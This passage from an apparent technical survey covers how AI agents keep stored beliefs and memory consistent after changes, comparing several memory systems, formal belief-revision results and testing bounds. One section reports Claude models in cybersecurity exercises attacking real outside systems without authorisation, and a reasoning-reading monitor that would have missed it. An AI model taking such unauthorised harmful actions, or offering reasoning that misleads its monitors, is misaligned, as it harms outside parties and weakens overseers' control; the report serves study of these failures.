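The models' own confidence could not replace such a program. They expressed the highest confidence in 87% of their proposals, and their confidence barely helped distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, misreported the version number it had just read, so the program should record that number itself.

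### Saying one thing and doing another

An agent may hold the right information and still act against it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid drawn in text. In three cases the researchers examined, the model correctly reported, when asked, that a direction was blocked, but chose that direction anyway.

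They also measured the gap across 3,194 moves. They estimated what the model believed from its internal activity, inferred how much it valued each position from its choices, and calculated

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action,

with both values worked out from the model's own estimated beliefs. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.9 to Ben being in charge and 0.1 to Ana, and reaching the right person is worth 1. Sending the lease to Ben has an expected value of 0.9 and sending it to Ana 0.1, so an agent that picks Ana has a gap of 0.8.

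Letting the model reason before it moved reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the estimates of its beliefs, already rough, became less precise. In situations the estimating program hadn't seen, it identified the model's exact position only 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The three blocked moves are therefore clearer evidence than the averages, though three is a small sample.

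*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that when a model makes two contradictory statements, it isn't obvious which one reflects its belief. An agent's actions provide more evidence, because they can contradict its words. If an agent reliably says Ben is in charge but reliably sends contracts to Ana, it has no settled belief about who is in charge.

### A false belief kept against the evidence

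In cybersecurity exercises where Claude models were wrongly told that they had no internet access, the models took harmful actions against real outside systems. Their professed belief that they were in a simulation wasn't stale, because it had never been true. In the terms of belief revision, the models needed to revise the belief (correct a mistake) rather than update it (reflect a change in the world), but they discounted the evidence against it.

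In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the incidents to Claude's apparent belief that its targets were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Researchers later reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the original run with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behavior more. In the original run, it had also noted several times that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real.

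The other models behaved differently. An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that the systems were real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so stopping may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed, almost without question, that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this, it went ahead much less often. Its behaviour depended on whether it believed it had permission, so a test of whether it knew its surroundings were real would have missed the problem.

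A model's written reasoning can also mislead monitoring programs. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads this reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the 30% rate is weak evidence about what they would do in a real system.

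## Keeping an agent's stored memory consistent after a change

An agent's notes are easier to repair than a model's weights, because a program can read each note, mark it and record what it was based on. But correcting a note isn't enough if the agent has already drawn conclusions from it and saved those too. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected false facts in an agent's memory but left an outdated conclusion in place. The agent then answered 90.7% of later questions correctly, compared with 99.6% when they also removed the conclusion.

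A full repair takes five steps:

1. When a new observation arrives, decide which existing notes it makes invalid.
2. Find the notes that might depend on those.
3. Test each possible dependence, since two notes can concern the same thing without either resting on the other.
4. Change the status of the notes that have lost their support, then look for notes that depended on them in turn.
5. Before the agent acts, block any action whose premises have failed.

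Doyle's and de Kleer's programs handled the fourth step using dependencies that the reasoning program supplied. An agent's notes, however, come from ordinary conversation, where people seldom state such dependencies.

### Judging old notes when a new one arrives

CUPMem, the prototype by Chao and colleagues, focuses on the first two steps. It files notes under a fixed scheme of subject areas, each divided into slots. After a new conversation, a model identifies what has changed and decides whether to keep each old note that the change might affect, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown.

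For the cyclist with the broken leg, the injury and the commute belong in different slots. CUPMem therefore searches both the slot that changed and other areas the change could affect, and adds some candidates from the whole store. When the user later asks for a commute plan, the answering model receives active notes as current facts and stale ones only as history. If the old value is unsafe and nobody has supplied a new one, CUPMem stops the model from using the old one.

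This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%. The largest gains came on questions with a false premise, where success rose from zero to 78.0% when both remarks concerned the same attribute and to 75.0% when the conflict was indirect. Practical requests remained difficult, with success rates of 32.0% and 43.0% in the same two cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system did better on these requests.

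Chao and colleagues built both CUPMem and the test, STALE. They fixed CUPMem's scheme before the evaluation and designed it separately from the test's list of topics, which rules out the crudest kind of tuning. But they designed CUPMem for the kinds of conflict that STALE contains.

A rerun by a rival group is reassuring on this point. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CUPMem with a Qwen3.5 model on a small subset of STALE's indirect conflicts. CUPMem scored 80.6%, compared with 58.9% for their own system, but it used nearly two million tokens per case, about four times as many.

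### StateGraph's links between notes

CUPMem doesn't store the reasons for a note, so a model has to guess afresh which notes are affected each time something changes. StateGraph, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, introduced in November, keeps a graph of these dependencies. The graph contains evidence (messages and tool outputs), states (claims drawn from the evidence) and pending actions. Each state records what it is about, its value, its evidence, a confidence level, and the times and conditions it covers. It also has one of five statuses:

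- **Current:** the agent may assert it as a fact.
- **Stale:** it has lost its support.
- **Uncertain:** the agent should flag it instead of asserting it.
- **Historical:** it used to be true, and the agent may use it to answer questions about the past.
- **Needs recomputing:** the agent derived it from something that has since changed.

Each link runs from a premise to the state or pending action that depends on it. Comparing every pair of states would take too long, so the program proposes pairs that share a person, task or time window, are connected by a tool call, or appear with words such as "because" or "so we can". A model then determines whether there is a dependence and which way it runs.

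Next, the model assesses whether the dependent state in each proposed link would still hold if the premise were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. The link is strict if the dependent state would fail. It is weak if the premise contributes something but the dependent state would survive or become undecided. If the premise makes no difference, the program discards the link.

When a premise later fails, the program looks for other support before changing anything:

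| Link to the failed premise | Other support survives | New status of the dependent state |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | Stale, or needs recomputing |
| Strict | Yes | Current |
| Weak | No | Uncertain |
| Weak | Yes | Current |

Looking for other support makes sense even behind a strict link. When the program proposed the link, the model judged that the state would fail without its premise, but new support may have arrived since.

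### The Friday flight and the 3pm review

In StateGraph's introductory example, an agent's memory contains two states, "the user is available on Friday afternoon" and "a 3pm review is feasible", and a pending action to schedule the review. The user then mentions a flight on Friday afternoon. That remark does not contradict the state about the review.

The algorithm keeps a queue of failed states whose dependents it still has to visit:

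1. The flight contradicts the user's availability, so the program marks that state stale and puts it in the queue.
2. The program takes it out of the queue and follows its strict link to "a 3pm review is feasible". Both states cover the same afternoon. The program looks for current support that doesn't run through the user's availability, finds none, marks the review stale and adds it to the queue.
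3. It takes the review out and follows the link to the pending action. The action's precondition has failed and has no other support, so the program blocks the action and sends it back to the agent for replanning.
4. Nothing depends on the action, so the queue is empty and the program stops.

A memory that changed only the contradicted note would still list the review as feasible, and the agent would schedule it during the flight.

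A few invented additions to the example show how the algorithm limits the effects of a change. Suppose the memory also says that the review will cover the March budget. This concerns the same meeting, but it would hold whether or not the user was free, so there is no link. If a note says that the user will probably join a team dinner on Friday, a free afternoon makes that more likely but not certain. The link is weak, so the algorithm marks the dinner as uncertain and doesn't continue to anything that depends on it. If the user had since arranged for a colleague to run the review, it would be feasible for a separate reason, and the agent could schedule it.

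### Results on longer chains

To test StateGraph, its developers wrote StateChangeBench, a set of 50 cases. In 10 of them nothing depends on the contradicted note. The other 40 have chains of one, two, or three or more dependent notes. For these, the score is

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed),

where "correct" counts the dependent notes that the program rightly invalidated, "wrong" those it should have kept, and "missed" those it should have invalidated. If three notes should go and a program removes two of them plus one sound note, it scores 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or about 67%.

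| System | One step | Two steps | Three or more | Sound notes invalidated (%) | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 5.2 | 12,500 |
| CUPMem | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 10.6 | 90,600 |
| CUPMem with StateGraph's propagation | 79.2 | 70.4 | 61.7 | 7.9 | 104,000 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 | 12.1 | 6,000 |

StateGraph's lead over CUPMem grows from 6.9 points at one step to 26.0 at three or more, and it uses about a seventh as many tokens. The 26.0-point lead comes from only 10 cases, which contain 30 dependent notes in total. StateGraph's developers wrote the cases and reimplemented CUPMem themselves. They used a single model (DeepSeek-v4-Flash), ran no significance tests, and no longer know how many runs the scores combine. On STALE, which other people wrote, StateGraph and their version of CUPMem scored about the same (52.0% and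 51.7%).

The growing lead makes sense, though, because a remark about a flight is less likely to resemble a note as the chain gets longer. Turning off propagation lowered the score at three or more steps from 75.1 to 17.9. The other parts of the design mostly prevent over-revision. Without the counterfactual question, the share of sound notes that StateGraph invalidated rose from 5.2% to 19.0%. Marking every state it reached as stale raised that share to 25.0%.

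### PACMI and dependency-tethered memory

Two systems from October 2026, both with the same lead author as StateGraph, make different choices. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a memory that labels each note as active, in need of verification, historical only, or superseded. When a new observation replaces a note, the system marks that note as superseded, any claim it supported as in need of verification, and any decision that used the claim as historical only. For questions about the present, the search program adds 0.12 to the relevance scores of active notes and subtracts 0.22 from those of superseded notes. Before the agent answers, a model checks whether the question assumes something that has been superseded.

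PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Human annotators supplied the links between notes, and propagation along those links may have contributed little. Without propagation, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057). Without the premise check, its errors on the 100 questions with outdated premises rose from 3 to 50. Each case had only six old notes, so the answering model nearly always received the new evidence even without propagation. Propagation might matter more in a larger store.

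The comparison also gives a good reason not to overwrite old notes. When a model rewrote them in place, the system answered only 42% of the questions about the past.

Wang and colleagues' *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* describes dependency-tethered memory, or Tether, the system that reduced faulty items published by an agent after something they depended on had failed from 62% to 0.3%. Tether records what a conclusion depends on when the agent reaches it, because the information is easiest to capture then. If a library has just passed verification, for example, the document naming the model file it uses is probably still in the conversation. The model that writes the note therefore lists the exact versions that the result depends on.

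When somebody revokes a signing key, Tether leaves the library's note unchanged. When the agent next retrieves the note, Tether follows the recorded links through the entire store. If any linked item has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the result as "not established" and has to check again. Following the links takes about 0.07 milliseconds and requires no model calls.

Agents using Tether made 2.54 checks per request, 37% fewer than agents that checked everything. A cruder rule, which withdrew every earlier pass after any failure, was just as safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether. Saving Tether's withdrawals permanently in the notes made it less safe, raising the share of faulty items published to 2.0%, because models writing later notes read the saved withdrawals as if they were statements from a conversation.

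| System | Source of the links | When a dependent note loses its status | If the note has another reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPMem | None stored; a model guesses which notes are affected | When new evidence arrives | The model decides |
| StateGraph | A model proposes and tests them | When new evidence arrives | It stays current |
| PACMI | Human annotation | When new evidence arrives | It is still downgraded |
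| Tether | A model writes them with each result | When the agent retrieves the note | The agent must check again |

Only StateGraph explicitly applies Doyle's rule that a belief is kept as long as at least one reason for it still holds. Under PACMI's rules, Ana's right to enter the building would need verification as soon as she lost her post, even though she still had her board seat. PACMI's test has no such case, so it couldn't reveal this problem.

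### Missing and invented links

A model that reads conversations can miss a dependence or infer one that doesn't exist, unlike the reasoning programs of 1979 and 1986. StateGraph's initial search proposed only 62.5% of the true links in StateChangeBench. Tether's writer recovered 99.8% of the links in its test conversations, but those conversations stated every dependence outright.

Tether's developers measured the damage by deleting some of its links at random:

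| Links deleted | Faulty items published, when the failure lay in something they depended on |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 21.2% |

Longer chains are more likely to break. If each link is missing with probability p, a chain of d links is broken with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵈ. For three links and p = 0.1, that is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. With ordinary notes, the agent published 71% of faulty items three or more links away, so with 10% of the links missing, one would expect it to publish about 0.27 × 0.71, or 19%.

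Links also went missing without deliberate damage. When a conversation stated the dependence some time after the agent had saved the result, Tether recorded 65.8% of the links, and the agent published 22.1% of the faulty items. Across all the timings tested, the agent published 1 of 370 faulty items when the chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

Invented links had a much milder effect than missing ones. Adding false links equal to 20% of the recorded ones doubled the checks on unaffected items, from 0.15 to 0.30 per item, but didn't make the agent less safe. Invented links cause over-revision instead of the under-revision that missing links cause, and in Tether that only means an extra check. The harm could be greater in StateGraph, where an invented strict link might cause a meeting to be cancelled unnecessarily. So a developer should lean towards recording doubtful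 links if checks take little effort, and be stricter if a false alarm would be disruptive.

The counterfactual question can lead a program to miss links, for the same reason that Gärdenfors couldn't recover reasons from an entrenchment ranking. Ana's post and her board seat each let her into the building, so she could still enter if she lost only one of them. A program that recorded only strict links would therefore link her access to neither, and its memory would still list her as having access after she lost both. StateGraph would probably do better by labeling both links weak, so her access would become uncertain once both reasons had gone, but it wouldn't go on to revise whatever depended on her access.

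Chae and colleagues propose recording a certificate, which is any set of premises that is enough on its own to guarantee the conclusion. For example, the certificate could be the premise that Ana has a board seat. If that stops being true, the program works out the conclusion again from all the premises, including her post, and records a new certificate.

A program doesn't need every link to find the conclusions that a correction makes wrong. Chae and colleagues asked a model to name only the notes that materially supported each conclusion. In five-step chains, following these links from a corrected fact reached only about half of the conclusions that depended on it, but at least 95% of those that were now wrong. Random links, matched in number and accuracy, reached only about two-thirds of the wrong ones. The conclusions followed simple yes-or-no rules that the model could see, so everyday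 conversation would be a harder test.

### Several agents sharing one memory

When agents share notes, one can correct a note while another is still using the old version. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, compare this to processors that share a computer's memory. Designers have to decide when other agents see a change, in what order they see changes, and what an agent should do when it reads conflicting versions. In March 2026 they wrote that nobody had formally defined consistency for such a memory. By June, Khan had produced a machine-checked hierarchy of consistency levels, which *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites.

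Conflicting writes are the most obvious problem. If one agent reads the firm's filing and records Ben as chief executive, and another then copies "Ana" from an old web page, a store that keeps only the last write will silently replace the right name with the wrong one. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) adds that a claim can look well supported merely because agents keep repeating it. Its system sends every write through the same fixed procedure, so anyone can replay a decision, and keeps both versions when the evidence is close.

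*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that marks each claim as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. When the system tracks the state of a software project, it compares the strength of the evidence first, so a change in the code outranks somebody's note. If the evidence is equally strong, the newer claim wins, and a model decides only if that doesn't settle the matter. The losing claim stays in the store. On 75 questions with conflicting sources, LatticeMind answered 97% correctly, compared with 61% for the best method of combining the agents' answers, such as voting or debate. The researchers hid the names of the sources so that the system couldn't pick the one called "authoritative".

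Agents can also make mistakes when their copies of stored memory are out of date, and refreshing the copies doesn't fully solve this. In an example from *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026), one agent writes a plan to ship an order, and the customer then cancels. A second agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirement, but it still ships the order because nobody has replaced the plan.

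The program PlanFence stores with each plan the versions of the facts it was based on. Before an important action, it gets the current version of each fact from the agent that owns it. If a fact has changed, PlanFence allows one new plan and blocks the action if that plan also fails the check. In 30 live runs with five agents, researchers changed a requirement after planning. Agents that checked only whether their copies of the facts were fresh followed the old plan every time, while those with PlanFence completed all 30 tasks correctly.

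PlanFence delayed each action by 143 to 237 milliseconds in simulations of mobile networks. Sending every change to every agent as it happened added 52 to 1,196 milliseconds per action, depending on how often the facts changed. Checking just before the action, as PlanFence does, is therefore better unless changes are rare. Like Tether, PlanFence can't detect a change in a fact that nobody recorded as an input.

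An agent may also leave a team and come back with old notes. Restoring all of them could bring back a hotel booking that the other agents have since replaced, while starting with an empty memory would lose the notes that are still correct. Xiong and colleagues built TRACE to check each note against what happened while the agent was away. In their test of conflicts that spread between agents, TRACE kept 93–98% of the valid information and rejected 98–99% of the invalid information. With two of the three models, however, starting with an empty memory led to slightly more correct answers than TRACE did, presumably because the other agents had recorded most of what the returning agent needed.

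Correcting a note in an agent's memory doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on the correction. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that completes an order after receiving notice that its approval has been revoked. The shared record is correct and the order goes through, so checking either one alone would find nothing wrong.

One study collected 398 pairs of runs in which one run met its obligations and the other didn't. After one kind of evidence was removed, such as whether an agent had received a message or which note an action relied on, the remaining records were identical in 82.4% of the pairs, so no auditor could have told those runs apart. In 360 ordinary logs, human annotators found 43 violations and couldn't decide in 29 cases. Most of the violations involved unsupported assumptions rather than revoked permissions,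 so the logs give little evidence of how often agents act on a note after somebody has corrected it. To measure that, a developer would have to log which agents received each correction and which version of the note each later action used.

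## Which guarantees of consistency can be had, and how to choose a method

Logs like these reveal an error only after the agent has made it. Before letting an assistant send contracts, a developer would like assurance that it will treat Ben as chief executive in every task, including untested ones. No method gives that assurance for everything a language model does. Some methods guarantee narrower things, such as the contents of a store or the output of one layer, and testing can put a likely upper bound on how often the whole system goes wrong.

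### A finite store in formal logic

The most complete guarantee applies to a finite store of sentences in propositional logic, which combines yes-or-no claims using "and", "or", "not" and "if". With n claims, there are 2ⁿ possible worlds. A program that ranks all these worlds and revises its beliefs by Grove's method satisfies all eight AGM postulates.

The guarantee assumes that somebody has translated the facts into logic correctly and supplied a sensible ranking. A store can satisfy every postulate and still be wrong about who runs the firm if nobody has entered the change. The guarantee also doesn't cover the model that reads the store, which may read "Ben signs contracts" and still address the envelope to Ana.

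Ranking every world is feasible only for tiny stores, since 50 claims give over a quadrillion worlds. To check a store for contradictions, programs called SAT solvers search for a single world in which all the sentences are true. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed world is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. A method that did would also quickly solve tens of thousands of other hard problems.

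Revision is harder still. To find out whether Ben signs contracts after an update, a program must show that he signs in all the closest worlds. To show that a world is among the closest, it must rule out every closer one, so one search runs inside another. Eiter and Gottlob (1992), in *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals*, proved that for several standard methods the problem is complete for a class called Π₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Eiter and Gottlob (1993), in *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions*, placed questions about a whole sequence of revisions in the same class, so a series of changes need not be harder than one.

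Restricting the language can reduce the computation needed. Horn rules allow statements such as "if Ana is on the board, she may enter the building" and "Ana and Ben are not both chief executive", which are enough for the firm example. A program can check Horn rules for consistency in linear time, but *Reasoning About Action and Change* points out that they can't express "a or b".

How much this helps depends on the method of change. *The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models* (2013) and *Database Repairs and Analytic Tableaux* give Eiter and Gottlob's results for Winslett's update, which accepts a change to a world if no smaller part of it would have been enough. *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017) covers Dalal's revision, which keeps the worlds where the fewest claims have to change. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) covers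 series of moderate revisions, which rank every world that fits the news ahead of every world that doesn't.

| Sentences in the store | Method of change | Cost of answering a question afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Winslett's update | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Horn rules | Winslett's update | As hard as proving that a set of sentences is contradictory |
| Horn rules, with short news | Winslett's update | Linear in the size of the store and the question |
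| Any | Dalal's revision | Harder than a consistency check, but easier than Π₂ᵖ |
| Horn rules with at most two claims each | Dalal's revision | The same as for any sentences |
| Any | A series of moderate revisions | A polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver |

These are worst-case results, and they assume, as is usual, that the complexity classes differ. The linear result suits the firm only while its store is Horn, and *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge* points out that the store may stop being Horn after an update. Suppose it contains "Ana is on the pay committee" and "Ben is on the pay committee", and is then updated to reflect that they are no longer both on it. Each of the smallest possible changes removes just one of the two statements, so the store should now contain "Ana or Ben is on the committee", which no set of Horn rules can express. The linear bound then no longer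 applies to the next update. Almeida and Casals add that large applications often need approximate methods, which may not keep the theoretical guarantees.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger reason to think that checking a store for consistency must sometimes be slow. It stated that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the consistency problem for sentences that join at most three claims with "or", grows exponentially with the number of claims, n. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it that month. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm in which the exponent grows more slowly than n. Aaronson (2026) describes the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n).

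The refutation doesn't make any real store quicker to check. The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can hold.

NP-completeness also doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because it is a fact about how problems translate into one another. Whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms remains open. Provan's results on assumption-based truth maintenance don't depend on the hypothesis either, since a program needs at least a million steps to write out a million minimal sets.

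Worst-case results are a poor guide to a typical store. Lance Fortnow points out in his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that even if no fast general method exists, solvers may work well on the problems people care about. A firm with a few hundred simple rules has little reason to worry about how much computation it takes to check them.

### Kumiho's proofs and what they cover

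Agents mostly write notes in ordinary language, so the formal results apply to those notes only if somebody connects the two. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) does this for a memory system called Kumiho. Each item in Kumiho has a series of numbered versions that never change, and a movable tag marks the current one. When a user who preferred warm colours says "I prefer cool tones now", the system creates a new version, links it to the old one and moves the tag. The agent's beliefs are the contents of the tagged versions.

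Park offers proofs that Kumiho satisfies five basic AGM postulates (success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency and extensionality). Park also offers proofs for relevance and core-retainment, two conditions that should stop a contraction from removing unrelated beliefs. Kumiho deliberately violates recovery, and Park does not settle whether it satisfies the two supplementary postulates. An automated suite of 49 scenarios found no violations of the seven properties covered by the proofs.

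The logic behind these proofs is very weak. It treats each stored fact as an independent claim that can't imply or contradict any other. If one item names Ana as chief executive and another names Ben, the store counts as consistent, because the logic can't state that a firm has only one chief executive. Park acknowledges that it can't express "at most one active preference per topic" and defends the choice of logic as a deliberate trade-off. Richer languages of the kind used for web ontologies provably can't satisfy the AGM postulates.

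The colour example also conflicts with the vacuity postulate. The logic treats "warm tones" and "cool tones" as independent claims, so they are formally compatible and vacuity requires the store to keep both. Kumiho drops "warm tones", as the user would want, but the proof doesn't describe that behaviour. Justifying it would require the rule that only one preference can be active, which the logic can't express.

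The proof of relevance has a gap too. Suppose one note contains both "Ana is chief executive" and "Ana is on the board". Contracting by the first belief removes the whole note, including the second. Relevance allows this only if the second belief helped to imply the first, and it didn't. Park treats being in the same note as enough of a connection. Storing one belief per note, which Park offers as an option, would avoid the over-revision.

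Other steps fall outside the proofs. A model turns conversation into structured facts, and it may record the same belief under different names on different days. Kumiho can trace the notes that depend on a changed one, but the agent must decide what to do about them. Another model then has to use the notes. On LoCoMo-Plus, a test of recall from long conversations, Kumiho retrieved the right memory for 395 of 401 questions, but a judge accepted only about 374 of the answers (93.3%).

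A database can also guarantee, without any logical reasoning, that it makes each change completely or not at all. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) describes a store that does this after checking each proposed change against a set of policies. If the program crashes after recording Ben's appointment but before withdrawing Ana's authority to sign, the store returns to its previous state instead of staying half updated.

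A store also needs a way to record that something is false. Kumiho treats a missing fact as false when the agent searches, so it doesn't distinguish "Ana doesn't sign contracts" from "nobody has recorded whether Ana signs contracts". *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026) recommends that agents record known negatives explicitly, including failed actions and rejected options.

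### Closure over the recorded links

The guarantee of StateGraph, the memory system that follows links between notes, covers lost support rather than contradictions. Under this guarantee, which Wang and colleagues call conditional invalidation closure, note A must not be current if it strictly depends on note B, B is no longer current, and A has no other support.

This property is close to Doyle's rule, but it applies only to recorded links and relies on a model's judgement about what counts as other support. A memory with no links satisfies it, however many outdated conclusions it contains, so Wang and colleagues measure violations against a reference list of dependencies that is the same for every system. The property also doesn't rule out needless revision. A memory that marked every note as stale would satisfy it and be useless, so a developer has to measure over-revision separately.

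Marking too many notes as stale can even create new violations. Suppose StateGraph wrongly marks Ana's board seat as stale, and nobody has recorded that her right to attend board meetings depends on it. While the seat was current, closure did not require the note about meetings to be marked stale, but now that note counts as a violation on the reference list.

*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveys memories of this kind and lists the reliability of dependency propagation as an open question. Closure is therefore best used to check that a program has followed its links correctly, but it can't show that the links are complete.

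### Making the answers to a fixed list agree

A solver can also work on a model's answers instead of a store. In BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2021, the solver receives the model's yes-or-no answers, each with a weight based on the model's confidence, and rules connecting them. It then flips answers to satisfy the rules as well as possible while keeping the total weight of the flipped answers low.

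Suppose a model's answers are that Ben is chief executive, with weight 0.9, and that he doesn't sign contracts, with weight 0.6. These answers conflict with the rule that the chief executive signs contracts. The solver changes the answer with the lower weight, so the result is that Ben signs contracts.

ConCoRD (Eric Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for handwritten rules. It takes several candidate answers to each question and uses a second model to estimate which pairs support or contradict each other. REFLEX (Kassner and colleagues, 2023) prompts a model for the reasons behind its answers, checks whether the model also labels those reasons as true, and applies a solver to the whole network of answers and reasons. The method made the model's beliefs 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent without reducing the accuracy of its answers.

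If the solver treats the rules as absolute and they don't contradict each other, its final answers are guaranteed to obey them. But the answers can be consistent with each other and still out of date. Suppose only the chief executive signs contracts, and Ben has replaced Ana in that job. If the model is 0.95 confident that Ana is chief executive and only 0.6 confident that Ben signs contracts, the solver will change the correct answer about Ben because it has the lower weight. The solver uses only the weights and rules it receives, so somebody has to give current evidence a higher weight.

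The guarantee also covers only the questions on the list, in the form given to the solver. The model's weights don't change, so a rephrased question can still get the old answer unless the program sends every new question through the solver too.

Training can build some of this consistency into the weights. In 2024 Diego Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned language models with a loss based on how probable it is that a set of facts and rules holds:

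loss = −ln P(the facts and rules hold).

The program calculates this probability from the model's separate probabilities for each claim. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to Ben being chief executive and 0.5 to his signing contracts. If the two are treated as independent, the rule "if Ben is chief executive, he signs" fails with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the loss is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. Raising the probability that he signs to 0.95 lowers the loss to about 0.05, but so does lowering the probability that he is chief executive to 0.1. The developer therefore has to include Ben's appointment among the facts, or training may make the model consistent by lowering the probability that he is chief executive.

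Calanzone and colleagues reported that the improvement carried over to similar facts the models hadn't seen in training. But a low average loss doesn't prove that any particular answer is consistent, so this training gives a weaker guarantee than running a solver each time. Other training goals don't guarantee coherent answers either. Li and colleagues cite a finding that methods for making a model's confidence match its accuracy can leave logical violations unchanged. The developer of Jev, the commercial model they tested, states that answers to separate questions may not be consistent with each other.

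### What a constrained edit preserves

AlphaEdit's constraint makes a much narrower guarantee, that one layer's output stays the same for each protected key k. For a slightly different key, k + e, the output changes by ΔPe, where ΔP is the change to the weights. The length of ΔPe is at most ‖ΔP‖ × ‖e‖. A small difference in the key therefore changes the output little if the edit is small, but this limit grows with the size of the edit.

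AlphaEdit meets the constraint only approximately, and even an exact version wouldn't guarantee the same answer after an edit, because later layers combine information from all the tokens in a prompt. If the key for "Ana" is protected but the key for "contracts" isn't, an edit can still change what the model writes about Ana's contracts.

None of this is logical consistency. If a model contradicted itself before the edit, a perfect constraint would preserve the contradiction.

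### What testing can establish

Testing applies to every method, and it covers the whole system, including the model that reads the store. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent tests. The probability that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The failure rates that are compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence are those for which this probability is at least 0.05, so

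p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.0099, or about 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 300 tests would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Even a 1% failure rate leaves little chance that a large set of beliefs is entirely correct. If 500 independent beliefs are each 99% reliable, the probability that all are right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and on average five are wrong. For a 95% chance that all 500 are right, each must fail less than about once in 9,700 times, and showing this would take roughly 29,000 tests without a failure.

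Beliefs aren't independent, which changes both calculations. If one mistake caused all the errors, the 500 beliefs could be right or wrong together, and the chance that all were right could be as high as 99%. But related questions also make a weaker test. If they double the variance, as in Phan and Nguyen's study of Vietnamese wards, 300 questions test the model only about as well as 150 independent ones, and the limit rises to 2%.

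The tests must also resemble the system's real work. Results from 300 direct questions about chief executives don't put a limit on how often an agent will send a lease to the wrong person. A developer who fixes the failures and reruns the same 300 tests can no longer use the formula, because those tests helped shape the system. After any change to the weights, the search program or the system prompt, the developer needs to test again with new questions.

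### Choosing a method

In the table below, a maintained store keeps dates, sources and the reasons for each conclusion. Plain retrieval searches a collection of pages without tracking how they depend on each other.

| | Editing | Retraining | Retrieval | Maintained store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change it suits | A few urgent corrections | Months or years | Hours or days | Minutes, if somebody records the change |
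| Facts that depend on the changed one | Someone has to list them | The model learns those that the new text covers | The reader has to work them out | A program follows the recorded links |
| Source for an answer | None | None | The page | The note and its reasons |
| Undoing one change | Hard after later edits | Hard | Remove the page | Withdraw the note |
| What is guaranteed | Roughly, one layer's output on chosen keys | Nothing | Nothing about the answer | The rules that the store enforces |
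| Typical failure | The consequences stay the same | The old answer is more common in the text | An old page appears beside the new one | Someone forgot to record a link |

Speed of change is the easiest of these to put a number on. Suppose a fact changes x times on average between one update of the model and the next, at random moments. Averaged over that period, the chance that the model's version is out of date is

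1 − (1 − e⁻ˣ)/x.

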